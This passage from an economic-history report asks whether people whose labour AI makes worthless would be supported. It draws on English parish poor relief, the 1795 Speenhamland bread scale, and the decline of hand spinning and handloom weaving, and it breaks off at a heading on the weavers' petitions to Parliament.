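# Historical poor relief as evidence on whether people displaced by AI would be provided for

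## The question and what past treatment of unneeded workers can show

Poor relief is public support for the destitute. English parishes began to fund it through a compulsory local property tax around 1600, and by the eighteenth century much of Western Europe had some mixture of public relief and church charity. The people who decided how much to give rarely received relief themselves. Their decisions left a long record of what happens to people whose work nobody wants to buy. That record is evidence on whether the owners of wealth and the officials who run the state would support most people if artificial intelligence meant that wages no longer did.

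Eight episodes bear most directly on whether people displaced by AI would be provided for. They are English parish relief before 1834, the replacement of hand spinners and handloom weavers by machines, the Poor Law reform of 1834, the famines of the 1840s and 1850s in Ireland and the Scottish Highlands, the building of welfare states in Germany and Britain, the treatment of old and disabled people, the oil states, and American factory towns that lost work to Chinese imports.

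In this report, provision means reliable material support for people who cannot live by selling their labour, so a soup kitchen that opens for one bad winter does not count. Displaced people are those whose labour has lost most or all of its market value because of machines, trade, crop failure or a change in land use. Leverage is whatever a group can withhold, or threaten to withhold, to obtain provision: its work, votes, military service or peaceful conduct.

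The question arises now because of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work more cheaply than people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) presents a model in which, once such AI arrives, the share of national income that goes to human work falls towards zero and the share that goes to physical capital, such as computers and robots, rises towards one. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder shift. In its extreme scenario, which is not a forecast, labour's share of American income drops from 60 percent to 45 percent by 2030. People with enough capital could live on its returns, but many have none. According to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent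 hold no stocks. People without capital would depend on transfers that other people choose to make.

### Affording provision and choosing it

The debate about people displaced by AI often conflates whether a society could afford to support them with whether it would. Economists who write about AI have mostly worked on the first question, or on which policy would support people best. Growiec and colleagues rank taxes and transfers by their effect on inequality, not by how likely they are to be adopted. Korinek and colleagues state that their model leaves out political economy.

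The economic historian Peter Lindert has done the most to separate the question of whether governments could provide for the poor from whether the people in charge wanted to. Lindert (2017) names three restraints that kept governments from redistributing much to the poor before the twentieth century. Most countries were too poor to have much surplus to share. States lacked fiscal capacity, the administrative means to collect taxes and spend them as intended. And most people could not vote. The first two restraints limit what a government can do, while the third concerns what the people in charge want to do. Economic growth loosens the first restraint but does not by itself change the third.

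Poor relief did not take a growing share of national income as countries became richer over the nineteenth century, though it should have if affordability were the main obstacle. Lindert (1998), in *Poor relief before the Welfare State*, found this by comparing Britain with the Continent between 1780 and 1880. He also found that richer countries gave the poor a larger share of national income than poorer countries did, but these countries also differed in their churches, towns and politics, any of which could explain the gap. The trend within countries matters more here because it shows what happened as incomes grew, and AI is expected to bring growth. Lindert (2013) reports in *Private Welfare and the Welfare State* that as late as 1930 no country spent as much as 5 percent of its income on public social programmes, whereas the Nordic countries later spent around 30 percent.

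Schooling is a harder test because spending on the poor would have paid for itself. Lindert estimates that the English government could have earned a competitive return on tax-funded primary education from the extra taxes paid by the adults it had schooled. By this estimate, England passed up the investment from about 1717 until the Fees Act of 1891. Lindert attributes this to the power of elites who opposed the taxes. The dates are uncertain because the estimate depends on what historians know about past interest rates and the premium for skilled work. The explanation is still plausible, because a landowner who paid the tax could lose money even if the economy as a whole gained.

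Ability still counts for something, because a small share of a very large income can be a lot of money. Write *s* for the share of national income that goes to recipients, *y* for average income per person, and *n* for recipients as a fraction of the population. The support each recipient gets is then

*b* = *s* × *y* / *n*.

Suppose a country gives 2.5 percent of its income, roughly the English peak before 1834, to the poorest tenth of its people. Each of them gets a quarter of the average income. If 80 percent of the population came to depend on the same 2.5 percent, each would get about 3 percent of the average, and average income would have to grow eightfold to keep the payment at its original level. With a constant population and growth of 15 percent a year, the rate that the economy reaches in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, that would take about fifteen years. After that,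 even grudging support would start to look comfortable, provided the givers were willing to keep giving the same share of income as the number of claimants multiplied.

### Six reasons to provide

Economists disagree about whether the willingness to provide would survive. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe a common worry that continued state support for citizens whose labour is nearly worthless would be a fragile equilibrium. They also give the reply that rich countries already make large transfers to the destitute, the disabled and the elderly. Which is the better guide depends on why people with power provide at all. Six reasons cover most of what historians have proposed, and each would leave different evidence.

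| Reason | How it works | Sign in a case |
|---|---|---|
| They will need the labour again | Employers support idle workers because that costs less than losing them before the next busy season. | Relief goes to able-bodied workers, rises in slack months, and shrinks once employers can do without them for good. |
| They fear disorder | Property owners pay to avoid riot, crime and revolt. | Relief rises after unrest, most of all near it, and falls when policing improves. |
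| The poor can vote | Politicians offer support to win or keep office. | Relief changes soon after the franchise (the rules on who may vote) changes. |
| They need soldiers | A state that relies on mass armies wants fit recruits and loyal families. | Benefits start or widen around a war, with soldiers and their dependants first in line. |
| The law gives a right | Officials must pay whoever meets the legal conditions. | A refused claimant can appeal and win, and payments continue when taxpayers object. |
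| The givers feel an obligation | Religion, sympathy or fellow feeling moves people to give. | Support reaches people who have no leverage of any kind. |

The first four reasons work through leverage. A legal right depends on leverage indirectly, because whoever can repeal the law can end the right. Obligation is the only reason that needs no leverage, so its strength matters. Lindert's findings on private giving are discouraging. American income per person rose enormously between 1800 and 1927, but private giving was slight at both ends of the period. In 1927 all American philanthropy came to 1.52 percent of national income, and the category that included welfare came to about a tenth of one percent. There was too little public welfare to have crowded out private charity. Lindert concludes that donors give for the "warm glow" of having given, and that a very small gift is enough to produce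 it. They also prefer recipients who resemble themselves.

Private charity is only part of obligation. A voter who would never give to charity may still support a tax that everyone pays, which makes the effects of sympathy and the franchise hard to separate. Extending the franchise may even cut relief, because a reform that gives votes to shopkeepers and small ratepayers but not to the poor can put relief in the hands of the people who feel its cost most. Pope argues that military pressure, more than concern for the poor, made European benefits universal, but that the same governments raised taxes on the working class to pay for them.

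Amsterdam in the first half of the nineteenth century shows how hard it can be to establish a single motive for poor relief. In a book that Boyer (2000) reviewed in *Logic of Charity*, the historian Marco van Leeuwen argues that the city's elite gave relief to keep a reserve of casual labour, prevent unrest, stop epidemics from spreading out of the poor districts, and do their religious duty. To support the first motive, he reports that 51 percent of the men who newly registered with the Municipal Charity between 1830 and 1854 worked at the port, which employed only 16 percent of the male workforce in 1859. Shipping was seasonal, and merchants wanted dockers available when ships arrived.

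Boyer finds the argument convincing on the whole but points to a missing test. If the elite funded relief to retain labour, spending on able-bodied men should have risen in bad years, but van Leeuwen mostly gives averages over long periods, which can hide such changes. The port figures also have a simpler explanation. Dockers were poor and often out of work, so many would have received relief whatever the donors' motives.

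Comparing the timing of changes is usually the best way to address this difficulty. Lindert calls the method a qualitative version of "differences in differences", a statistical technique that compares changes across places instead of levels. For each proposed cause, one notes when and where it changed and checks whether aid changed at the same times and places. A cause that stayed flat while aid rose cannot explain the rise. The method works less well when several causes change together, as incomes, voting rights and governments' ability to collect taxes did in much of Europe between 1870 and 1940. Episodes in which only one cause changed are therefore more informative than their size suggests.

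### What to ask of each case

The same questions apply to all eight episodes:

- Who was unneeded, and what had made their labour worthless?
- What did they receive, in money or food and as a share of national income, and did they survive?
- Who paid?
- Who decided?
- What leverage did the recipients have?
- Did the support last, and if it ended, what ended it?

The second question has several parts because a relief system can do well on one measure and badly on another. In Amsterdam, about a quarter of the population received regular relief each year between 1829 and 1854, nearly four in five of the city's poor by van Leeuwen's estimate, as reported by Boyer. By coverage, that is one of the most generous systems on record. Yet the payments were too small to live on, and families made up the rest with odd jobs, shop credit, pawned goods and help from neighbours. National spending figures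 can also look generous when payments were too small to live on. Death rates, where they exist, are a useful check because they include people whom relief failed to reach.

The poor in Amsterdam paid for part of their own relief. The city's five largest charities drew 37 percent of their income from collections, gifts and bequests, 31 percent from property they owned or sold, and 23 percent from a city subsidy. The city raised most of its revenue by taxing food, so the poor contributed each time they bought bread. The living rich and middle classes covered less than 40 percent of the cost. This system is weak evidence that the rich will support people who have nothing, because the people it supported still had wages and paid tax when they spent them.

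Churches distributed most of Amsterdam's poor relief, and each helped only people who had been members for a set number of years. Protestants who did not qualify had to apply to the Municipal Charity. Such rules determine who can claim relief, so changing them can cut people off even if the official rate of relief is not reduced.

### Limits of the evidence

Eight cases are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent. Three of them concern the same English institutions within a century, and the British ministers who dealt with the Irish famine had just been through the debate over the English Poor Law. A pattern that holds in six of the eight cases may reflect two or three separate experiences.

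Even the basic counts of technological unemployment are poor. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, reviewed the historical research and found only a handful of case studies, most of which look at a single country. Some studies count technological unemployment only when the overall unemployment rate rises, while others count any job lost to a machine, even if somebody else gets a new one. *A historical episode of job-destroying technology*, from the journal Past & Present, explains that nobody can say exactly how many women lost their work as hand spinners because Britain had no labour force survey at the time.

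Well-documented countries are also overrepresented in the evidence. An essay for UN DESA, the United Nations' economic and social department, focuses its history of policy responses to new technology on developed countries, partly because many others have yet to go through an industrial revolution. This focus probably makes past societies look more generous than they generally were, because officials kept accounts of the relief they gave but had nothing to record where they gave none. Lindert conjectures that missing data usually mean a lack of aid. This fits public relief better than help from kin and neighbours, which could keep people alive without leaving any records. Some historians of the Low Countries also put relief before 1800 higher than Lindert does.

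The most serious limit is that no past society had nearly everyone's labour lose its value at once. Schneider and Vipond think the First Industrial Revolution, from about 1750 to 1850, may be the only precedent of the right scale, but Britain was hiring factory hands, miners, servants and soldiers throughout those years. The Industrial Revolution may also have been too small a change to serve as a precedent. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, signed an open letter that described the coming change as "larger than the Industrial Revolution" (Fortune, *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, 2026).

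In each of the eight cases, most people's work was still needed, even if the work of those in trouble was not. The cases can therefore show what happened to relief when one source of leverage weakened and the others remained, but not what would happen if all of them disappeared together. The cases could also make future provision look less likely than it is, because none of the governments, even in the richest oil states, had the income that transformative AI might produce. A hard-pressed Victorian ratepayer's refusal to fund relief is only modest evidence about people who could give far more and hardly notice.

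## English parish relief and the Speenhamland scale, 1601–1834

For more than two centuries before 1834, English law required each parish to support its own poor. Historians call this system the Old Poor Law because Parliament then replaced it with a harsher one. Parishes were the smallest units of local government, and England and Wales had about 15,000 of them, often only a few square miles each. The system is relevant to displaced workers because, from about 1750, it supported growing numbers of healthy adults whom farmers needed for only part of the year.

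### How parish relief worked

Parliament set up the system in acts of 1597–98 and 1601. According to Boyer, real wages had fallen by about 60 percent over the sixteenth century, and four poor harvests in a row brought famine conditions in 1595–98. The Crown had also closed the monasteries, almshouses and religious guilds that used to help the poor. Boyer sees the acts as an attempt to prevent starvation and keep order.

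In each parish, local property owners served as overseers of the poor. They set the property tax, known as the poor rate, and spent it on people who could not support themselves. The acts required them to put able-bodied adults to work, apprentice poor children, and give money to people too old, ill or disabled to work. They mostly gave outdoor relief, meaning money or goods for people living in their own homes. In 1723 Parliament allowed parishes to refuse relief to anyone who would not enter a workhouse, but many of the workhouses that parishes then opened did not last. Local magistrates supervised the overseers, and an applicant could ask the magistrates to order payment.

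A person had a right to relief in only one parish, their place of settlement. People could gain a settlement by birth, marriage or apprenticeship, and unmarried servants could also gain one by working in a parish for a full year. Under the Settlement Act of 1662, a parish could send away a newcomer who looked likely to need relief if it acted within forty days. From 1795 it had to wait until the newcomer applied for relief. Boyer reports that parishes used these powers selectively, against single women, older workers and men with large families. A migrant who lost work might therefore be entitled to relief only in a village they had left decades earlier.

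The historian Paul Slack estimates that a third or more of parishes regularly collected a poor rate in 1660 and that all of them did by 1700. By then they spent nearly 1 percent of national income, which Slack reckons was enough to keep 5 percent of the population all year. Most recipients were old people, orphans, and widows with young children. According to Kelly and Ó Gráda's *The Old Poor Law* (2009), the largest weekly payment in Norfolk doubled over the seventeenth century, and by about 1700 a person could live on a shilling a week.

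### Why southern farm workers became surplus

After 1750, relief began to reach many more people who could work. In the south and east, men made up about a third of recipients in 1760 and nearly two-thirds in 1820. Farmers there had responded to rising grain prices by specialising in grain, which needs many workers at harvest and few in winter, so labourers could be out of work once the harvest was over. Demand for labour was steadier in districts that raised animals.

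Families also lost earnings they had relied on in winter. Women and children had worked at home spinning wool, making lace and plaiting straw, and all these trades declined. An older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, describes spinning around Reading, in Berkshire, as plentiful and well paid in 1793 but harder to get and worse paid afterwards. Men's real wages as farm day labourers had also fallen, by an average of 19 percent in fifteen southern grain counties between 1767–70 and 1795.

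Historians disagree about whether enclosure, the fencing of common land into private farms, added much to rural hardship. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) counts it among the main causes because families lost places to keep animals and grow food. Boyer is more sceptical, since recent research suggests few labourers had common rights to lose.

The north had the same Poor Law but a very different labour market. Farm labourers' real wages there were about 50 percent higher in the 1820s than in 1770, and the textile districts of Lancashire and Yorkshire offered women and children more work.

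### The Berkshire scale of May 1795

By the spring of 1795, war with France had made it hard to import grain, harvests had been poor, and food riots had broken out. On 6 May the Berkshire magistrates met at the Pelican Inn in Speenhamland, near Newbury. They decided against fixing wages by law, urged farmers to pay more, and adopted a scale of allowances tied to the price of bread. The resolution, which The Victorian Web reproduces, covered "all poor and industrious men and their families" who did what they could to support themselves.

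The scale started from a large loaf weighing 8 pounds 11 ounces. When that loaf cost 1 shilling, or 12 pence, a man was to have 3 shillings a week, and his wife and each other member of the family 1 shilling and 6 pence. For every penny that the loaf rose above a shilling, the man was to have another 3 pence and each dependant another penny. If *p* is the price of the loaf in pence and *d* is the number of dependants, including the wife, the guaranteed weekly income in pence was

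*G* = 3*p* + *d*(*p* + 6).

| Household | Loaf at 1s | Loaf at 1s 4d |
|---|---|---|
| Single man | 3s | 4s |
| Couple | 4s 6d | 5s 10d |
| Couple with two children | 7s 6d | 9s 6d |

The parish paid only the difference between this income and what the family earned. If a couple with two children together earned 6 shillings a week, the parish would add 1s 6d when a loaf cost 1 shilling and 3s 6d when it cost 1s 4d. Bread would have risen in price by a third and the family's total income by 27 percent, so the guarantee covered most of the increase but not all of it.

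Up to the guaranteed level, the same family would lose a shilling of relief for each extra shilling it earned, so it gained nothing by earning more. If the employer cut the wage by a shilling, the parish would make up the loss. The scale's later critics based their case on these two features.

### How widely parishes used such scales

The meeting at the Pelican Inn gave its name to a whole period of English poor relief, but magistrates had already used bread scales in other years since 1750 when wheat was expensive, and few parishes kept one for long. Boyer notes that parishes typically adopted scales when food prices were high, as in 1795–96 and 1800–01, and dropped them when prices fell. Block and Somers cite a study of sixteen Berkshire parishes that found none using the Speenhamland scale at any time up to 1834. They also cite records from more than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex,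 where spending rose and fell with the price of wheat, both in parishes with a bread scale and in those that helped the hungry in other ways, such as buying and distributing grain.

Scales returned after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, this time mainly to calculate winter unemployment pay. Wheat prices had collapsed, farmers were employing fewer people, and machines were replacing hand threshing, the main indoor job in winter. Ardleigh, an Essex parish that had managed without a scale through the wartime shortages, adopted one in 1823 and another in 1831. By then critics had been attacking scales for decades.

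Most relief for able-bodied workers in these years therefore came in other forms. Many southern parishes paid a small weekly sum to labourers with four or more young children. Other parishes supported unemployed farm workers through the winter, put them to work on the roads, or sent them round the farms and refunded the farmers part of their wages. In one Kent parish in the 1830s, 60 percent of farm labourers and small farmers needed relief during the winter.

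### What England spent, and how that compared with the Continent

Relief spending rose faster than the economy for seventy years, and much of the increase came before the Berkshire magistrates met. By Lindert's estimates, which Boyer reproduces, it rose from 1.0 percent of GDP in 1748–50 to 1.6 percent in 1776, 2.15 percent in 1803 and a peak of 2.7 percent in 1818–20, then fell to 2.0 percent in 1831.

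In 1802–03 parishes relieved a little over a million people, or 11.4 percent of the population. The share was 20.0 percent in Berkshire and 22.6 percent in Sussex but only 6.7 percent in Lancashire. Using the previous section's formula, which divides the share of income spent by the share of people relieved, average relief per recipient was about 19 percent of average income. This figure is rough because some of the money went on administration and many people received relief for only part of the year. It still shows that relief usually topped up a family's other income. Among low-wage farming families between 1821 and 1840, relief made up about 8 percent of the household budget.

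England was unusually generous by European standards, but scholars disagree about how long this was true. Boyer, following Lindert, says the gap with the Continent was large between 1795 and 1834 and relatively small before and after. But Kelly and Ó Gráda report that England spent eight times as much per head on poor relief as France on the eve of the French Revolution. Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, put the ratio at 7.5 in the 1780s. They find that in the 1820s England spent 2.5 times as much per head as the Netherlands and 5 times as much as Belgium.

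The conflict may come partly from the choice of measure. English relief was still under 2 percent of GDP in the 1780s, so even a large ratio between English and French relief could reflect only a modest difference in the share of income spent. If the gap opened only in the 1790s, that would suggest a change in English farming, prices or politics. If England was already far ahead before then, the compulsory poor rate and the legal right to relief are more likely causes, since continental relief relied on donations, endowments and subsidies, and local authorities there had more freedom to refuse it.

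### Why ratepayers paid

Boyer's explanation for the rise starts with who controlled the parish. Acts of 1782 and 1818 gave people who occupied more property more votes in the vestry, the meeting that ran parish affairs. In most rural parishes this put the farmers who hired labour in charge. They could lay men off in winter, let the parish support them, and still have enough workers at harvest. Shopkeepers, artisans and families who farmed without hired help bore part of the cost through the poor rate.

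An invented example illustrates the incentive. Suppose a farmer needs a labourer for forty weeks a year, and the labourer will move to a town unless he has 8 shillings a week all year. Keeping him through the twelve idle weeks would cost the farmer 96 shillings. If the parish supports him instead, and farmers who hire labour pay two-thirds of the poor rate, those farmers together contribute 64 shillings and the other ratepayers contribute 32. The farmer who laid him off pays only a fraction of the 64.

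The pattern of relief mostly fits Boyer's account. Relief to able-bodied men was highest in the grain-growing south and lower in pasture districts, and parishes often spent two or three times as much in winter as in spring or summer. But grain alone does not predict spending. Oxfordshire and Durham had almost the same share of land under the plough, about 55 percent, yet in 1831 Oxfordshire spent nearly 17 shillings per head on relief and Durham less than 7. Agriculture employed over half of Oxfordshire's people and only a fifth of Durham's. This difference is still compatible with Boyer's account, since Durham's farm labourers had other possible employers and its farmers would have had less control over the poor rates.

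Boyer also points out that spending fell after the 1834 reform, which weakened the farmers' political power. This is limited evidence that their power had kept spending up, because the reform also set out to restrict relief directly.

Fear of disorder explains the timing of the 1795 scale better than the harvest does. The magistrates met in May, during a wave of food riots and with revolution under way in France. *From Public Charity to Putting the Poor to Work* (Rodriguez 2014) argues that they wanted both to relieve hunger and to keep the riots from becoming political. But fear of riots cannot easily explain why parishes kept paying child allowances and winter relief in quiet years as well as bad ones.

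The law also limited how far ratepayers could refuse. Parliament obliged every parish to raise a rate, and settled paupers had a recognised claim on it. But judges narrowed one important route to that claim as it became more expensive to honour. Deakin and Shuku (2026), in *Exploring Computational Approaches to Law*, analysed the language of 243 reported decisions on whether a worker had gained a settlement by a year's service. In 1737 a judge could still argue that courts should read the settlement acts generously because the acts restricted people's liberty. From the 1780s the language became more restrictive, and judges began to hold that work paid by the week or month did not amount to a yearly hiring. Restrictive language was also more common in recessions.

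Most of these lawsuits were between parishes, each trying to make the other pay. A writer in the 1730s complained that "Every parish is in a state of expensive war with all the rest." Narrowing settlement by hiring left the right to relief in place but sent more people back to the places they had left, often when work was scarce and they most needed help. Total spending kept rising through these decades, so the courts affected where the poor could claim relief more than whether England supported them.

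The historian Steven King puts more weight on local custom, and contrasts a relatively generous south and east with a grudging north and west. Kelly and Ó Gráda's figures partly support this. The gap between the two regions probably went back to the beginnings of the Old Poor Law, and counties that spent heavily in 1776 generally still did in 1831, with a correlation of 0.79. Parishes with more resident gentry also spent slightly more. But counties with higher wages spent more too, which suggests that some of the apparent generosity was just a higher cost of living. Stable customs also cannot explain why national spending nearly tripled as a share of income.

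Boyer's account is the best explanation for the growth of relief to able-bodied men. It does not explain the pensions that parishes had paid to widows and old people since the seventeenth century, which owed more to law and custom. This is a bad sign for displaced people, because southern labourers had bargaining power even in winter, when farmers knew they would need them for the harvest. A worker whom no employer expected to hire again would have had only a pensioner's claim to relief, and parishes had never had to support a fifth of a county's population on that basis.

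Some ratepayers may also have supported the system because they expected to need it themselves, a reason unrelated to the harvest. Block and Somers point out that small farmers, craftsmen and shopkeepers sometimes paid the rate in good years and drew relief in bad ones.

### Whether relief prevented famine and riots

Relief probably helped to end famine in England, though it was not the only cause. *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages* found that in medieval England bad harvests raised deaths at every level of society, from unfree tenants to the nobility. By 1650 this link had weakened considerably outside London, even though real wages were falling. In London it lasted another century, despite higher wages. In both places it disappeared at about the time systematic relief arrived.

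The match in timing is suggestive, but if Slack is right, as few as a third of parishes were regularly collecting a poor rate in 1660, after much of the improvement had taken place. Deaths were also no more volatile in the north than in the south, although northern parishes spent much less per head. Kelly and Ó Gráda suggest that northerners had steadier work and a cheaper, more nutritious diet of oats, barley and milk.

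England also suffered two serious crises after the system was in place everywhere. About 170,000 more people than usual died in 1727–30, over 3 percent of the population, and about 80,000 in 1740–42. Influenza probably accounts for part of the first crisis, and in both the deaths continued long after food prices had peaked. Even so, these episodes count against Szreter's stronger claim in *How Elizabethan law once protected the poor* that the poor laws ended widespread famine in England more than 150 years before any other European country managed it. Kelly and Ó Gráda themselves conclude only that relief coped with minor food shortages and kept destitution down but could not handle major shocks.

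Greif and Iyigun have the most systematic evidence on riots. They recorded the money available for relief in 39 English counties at six dates between 1685 and 1815, and counted the food riots in the years after each date. Counties with more money for relief had fewer riots from the late seventeenth century until about 1800, after allowing for differences such as population, wealth and wheat prices. An earlier version of the work, *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations* (2012), also concludes that relief reduced violent resistance to new technology.

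These results need some caution. For four of the six dates, the measure of relief is the total local tax that each county raised, and only part of that went to the poor. Unrest may also drive spending, so Greif and Iyigun predict relief from each county's usable land and its losses in the Black Death. But usable land could affect riots through the food supply as well as through relief.

The calming effect of relief faded in the early nineteenth century, just as spending peaked. Relief may no longer have satisfied people whose grievance was a lack of work rather than a bad harvest. The counties with the most unrest may also have begun spending the most, which would hide any benefit. Either way, ratepayers who paid for relief to keep the peace were getting less peace by the time of the Swing riots of 1830.

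### Whether the scale degraded the poor

For more than a century, writers of very different politics agreed that Speenhamland had been a disaster. The royal commission behind the 1834 reform blamed relief for idleness and early marriage. Marx and Engels blamed the farmers, who they thought had cut wages because the parish would make up the difference. In the best-known version, *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that the scale depressed wages and degraded rural workers because it arrived when trade unions were illegal. He thought the same allowances might have raised wages if workers had had unions to defend them.

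Mark Blaug began the defence of parish relief in two articles in 1963 and 1964. He argued that rural England had more workers than it could employ at a living wage, and that relief kept them fit enough to work and shared out what work there was. On this view, high relief spending was a result of poverty, not its cause. Block and Somers later collected the evidence published since then. If hardly any Berkshire parish used the scale, it can't have ruined the county's workers. Spending also fell almost as soon as wheat became cheaper, which would be surprising if allowances had made people permanently dependent.

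The estimates of farm output also show no sign of the collapse in effort that the commission described. By one estimate, English wheat production more than doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men working in agriculture grew by only about 8 percent between 1811 and 1831. The figures for farm labour in the south-east are little more than guesses, and one of the more sceptical economic historians thinks that output per worker was flat or rose only slightly.

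Wages are the most direct test of Polanyi's argument. In the southern grain counties, day labourers' real wages fell before 1795, stayed roughly constant until 1824, and by 1832 stood about 10 percent above their 1770 level. If the scale had driven wages down, most of the fall should have come after 1795. Block and Somers add that a farmer who cut pay would have risked losing his best workers to the next parish, often within walking distance.

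The critics were right about some things. Men on make-work schemes had little reason to work hard, since they could hardly lose jobs that existed only to occupy them, and employers complained about it. Where a parish applied the scale strictly, a family below the guaranteed income had nothing to gain from extra work. Child allowances may also have encouraged larger families by the 1820s. Boyer's 1989 study found evidence of this for 1826–30, as Malthus had predicted, although Kelly and Ó Gráda found no sign that relief had raised population growth in the late eighteenth century. If Boyer is right about the vestries, the critics were also right that farmers were passing labour costs on to their neighbours. Farmers could do this without cutting wages, by laying men off for the winter.

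### From Berkshire to Nixon's income plan

Polanyi's version was still influential in 1969, when President Richard Nixon's administration was preparing the Family Assistance Plan, a guaranteed minimum income for poor American families. The guarantee was $1,600 a year for a family of four, according to The Correspondent. Martin Anderson, a White House adviser who opposed the idea, circulated a short history of Speenhamland made up largely of extracts from Polanyi. Its message was that the minimum income had become a maximum. Nixon had his staff find out whether Polanyi was right.

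The Correspondent says the memo completely changed Nixon's mind. That is hard to reconcile with his decision to send the plan to Congress, though he added a requirement that recipients without jobs register with the Department of Labor. The House passed the plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155, but the Senate blocked it. Some senators objected to the cost, while some Democrats wanted a higher guaranteed income. Speenhamland affected how the administration presented the plan, but there is little evidence that it decided the vote.

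The comparison was poor in any case, because the Berkshire scale, as Rodriguez notes, topped up earnings only to a fixed level, whereas a basic income is an unconditional payment that people keep whatever they earn. Under the scale, the couple in the earlier example, who have two children and earn 6 shillings a week when bread costs a shilling, would have 7s 6d in total. With a basic income of 7s 6d, they would have 13s 6d and would keep anything more they earned.

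For a family with no earnings, the two schemes would pay the same 7s 6d, but they would differ in who could refuse to pay it. The Berkshire resolution left local magistrates to judge whether a man was trying hard enough to support himself, and a family without a settlement in the parish could be sent to another one.

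## Hand spinners and handloom weavers replaced by machines

Hand spinning, which southern farm families lost as winter work in the 1790s, was the largest manufacturing trade in Britain. Machines destroyed it within a few decades and then slowly ruined the handloom weavers, who turned the yarn into cloth. These workers are the closest parallel to people displaced by AI, because machines took away the value of their skills while the country as a whole grew richer.

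### The end of hand spinning

Around 1770, about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 percent of the population, spun wool, cotton or flax by hand, according to the economic historian Benjamin Schneider's article in Past & Present. Nearly all of them were women and children. Schneider's *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023) estimates that up to a fifth of all women and children did this work. Spinners were paid by the piece and earned modest wages. *Stranded Spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) concludes that a single woman could live on these wages but could hardly have supported children alone.

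Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, much faster than demand for yarn. Machines replaced hand spinning in cotton first, then in wool and flax. In the 1790s the new factories paid about twice what hand spinners had typically earned, but few of the women who lost work could get jobs there. The first mills stood beside rivers in the Peak District and Lancashire, while hand spinners lived all over the country, often with husbands who worked on farms. Many mill owners recruited orphans from the parishes instead. By 1851 the factories employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of these workers were men and boys.

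Schneider traces the loss of hand spinning through a series of surveys. Arthur Young, who toured England around 1770, found spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1797 another survey found only a handful of places where women had little work or only seasonal work. But of the 1,563 parishes that answered a royal commission's questions about the poor in 1834, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and another 14 percent reported none. Among the parishes that Young had also covered, more than 40 percent had once had spinning and none still did. Grain farms were also hiring fewer women and children, so machines did not cause all of this unemployment, but several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

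The government did nothing specific to replace the lost income. Parliament investigated distress among Lancashire spinners in 1780 but took no action. A pamphlet published that year proposed taxing the machines, but nothing came of it. Most families got parish relief instead. *The Industrial Revolution* says the Berkshire magistrates meant their allowances partly to make up for lost spinning money, and argues that the allowances made it easier to introduce the new machines by easing distress and preventing agitation. If so, ratepayers were paying to prevent unrest while mill owners in other counties took most of the profit.

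Spinners had almost no leverage. They could not vote, and they worked in separate cottages. Schneider's *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* suggests that the yarn dealers they worked for could act together to hold down pay. Crowds destroyed some machines in the 1770s but did not stop their spread. The loss of work was also hard to see, because officials saw a woman without spinning work as the wife of a badly paid labourer rather than as unemployed. If the parish helped her at all, it did so by topping up her husband's income.

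### From boom to poverty in handloom weaving

Cheap machine-made yarn at first meant more work for weavers, most of whom still used handlooms. One weaver told a parliamentary committee that he had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797 but only 5s 6d in 1834, a fall of 79 percent, although he was working two hours longer each day. John Maxwell, a Scottish member of Parliament, quoted this evidence in an 1835 debate (Hansard, *Hand loom weavers*). Flour had become cheaper, but the weaver's weekly pay bought only 81 pounds of it, down from 281.

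One man's pay may not be typical, and measuring from 1797, a good year, makes the fall look larger. But the MP for Belfast described a similar fall there, from between 15 and 25 shillings to between 3s 10d and 6 shillings, with whole families working up to sixteen hours a day. An opponent of the weavers' bill replied that a family could earn 25 shillings between them, more than a farm labourer. The accounts probably differ partly because weavers made different kinds of cloth, and power looms were slower to take over patterned and fashionable fabrics. The weavers' supporters said that 800,000 people lived by weaving. That figure covers silk, wool and linen as well as cotton, and probably includes weavers' families.

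For weavers, displacement mostly meant lower pay rather than no work. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, witnesses around 1840 said that power looms had put comparatively few handlooms out of use, even in the cotton trade, where power looms were most common. In another debate, recorded in Hansard, a speaker said that there was more than enough work for every weaver, but that a man in constant work earned only 5 or 6 shillings a week. Low wages also slowed the adoption of power looms, because handloom wages for low-grade cloth had fallen so far that a power loom saved the employer almost nothing.

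### Why weavers stayed

Plain weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so people who had lost other work, including migrants from Ireland, kept joining the trade as its wages fell. Families with too little to live on put their children to work at the loom at eight or ten, which added to the competition for work.

Leaving handloom weaving was difficult. In 1827 the House of Commons' Select Committee on Emigration, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, found that most other work already had too many applicants. Many country weavers also rented a few acres at a high rent, which they paid from their weaving, so they could not simply move to a town. Maxwell said that trade unions kept weavers out of better-paid crafts to protect their members' wages. John Bowring, a free-trade member who opposed Maxwell's bill, pointed out that weavers who moved to power-loom factories had often done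 better, and that farm labourers were migrating to take factory jobs for which weavers were already half trained. Factory work was probably a more useful option for a weaver's children than for a weaver of fifty.

Karl Marx extended his criticism of parish relief to the weavers, arguing that it let employers go on using handlooms and kept weavers in a hopeless competition with machines for decades. *Speenhamland, automation and the basic income* (Pitts, Lombardozzi and Warner, 2017) presents this argument as a warning about basic income today. Relief may have had this effect in some places, but it is unlikely to be the main reason weavers' wages fell. Lancashire, the centre of cotton weaving, relieved a much smaller share of its people than the southern farming counties. Wages also fell in Belfast, and Ireland had no poor law until 1838. Wages fell in all of these places because the trade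 was overcrowded and easy to enter.

### What weavers asked of Parliament

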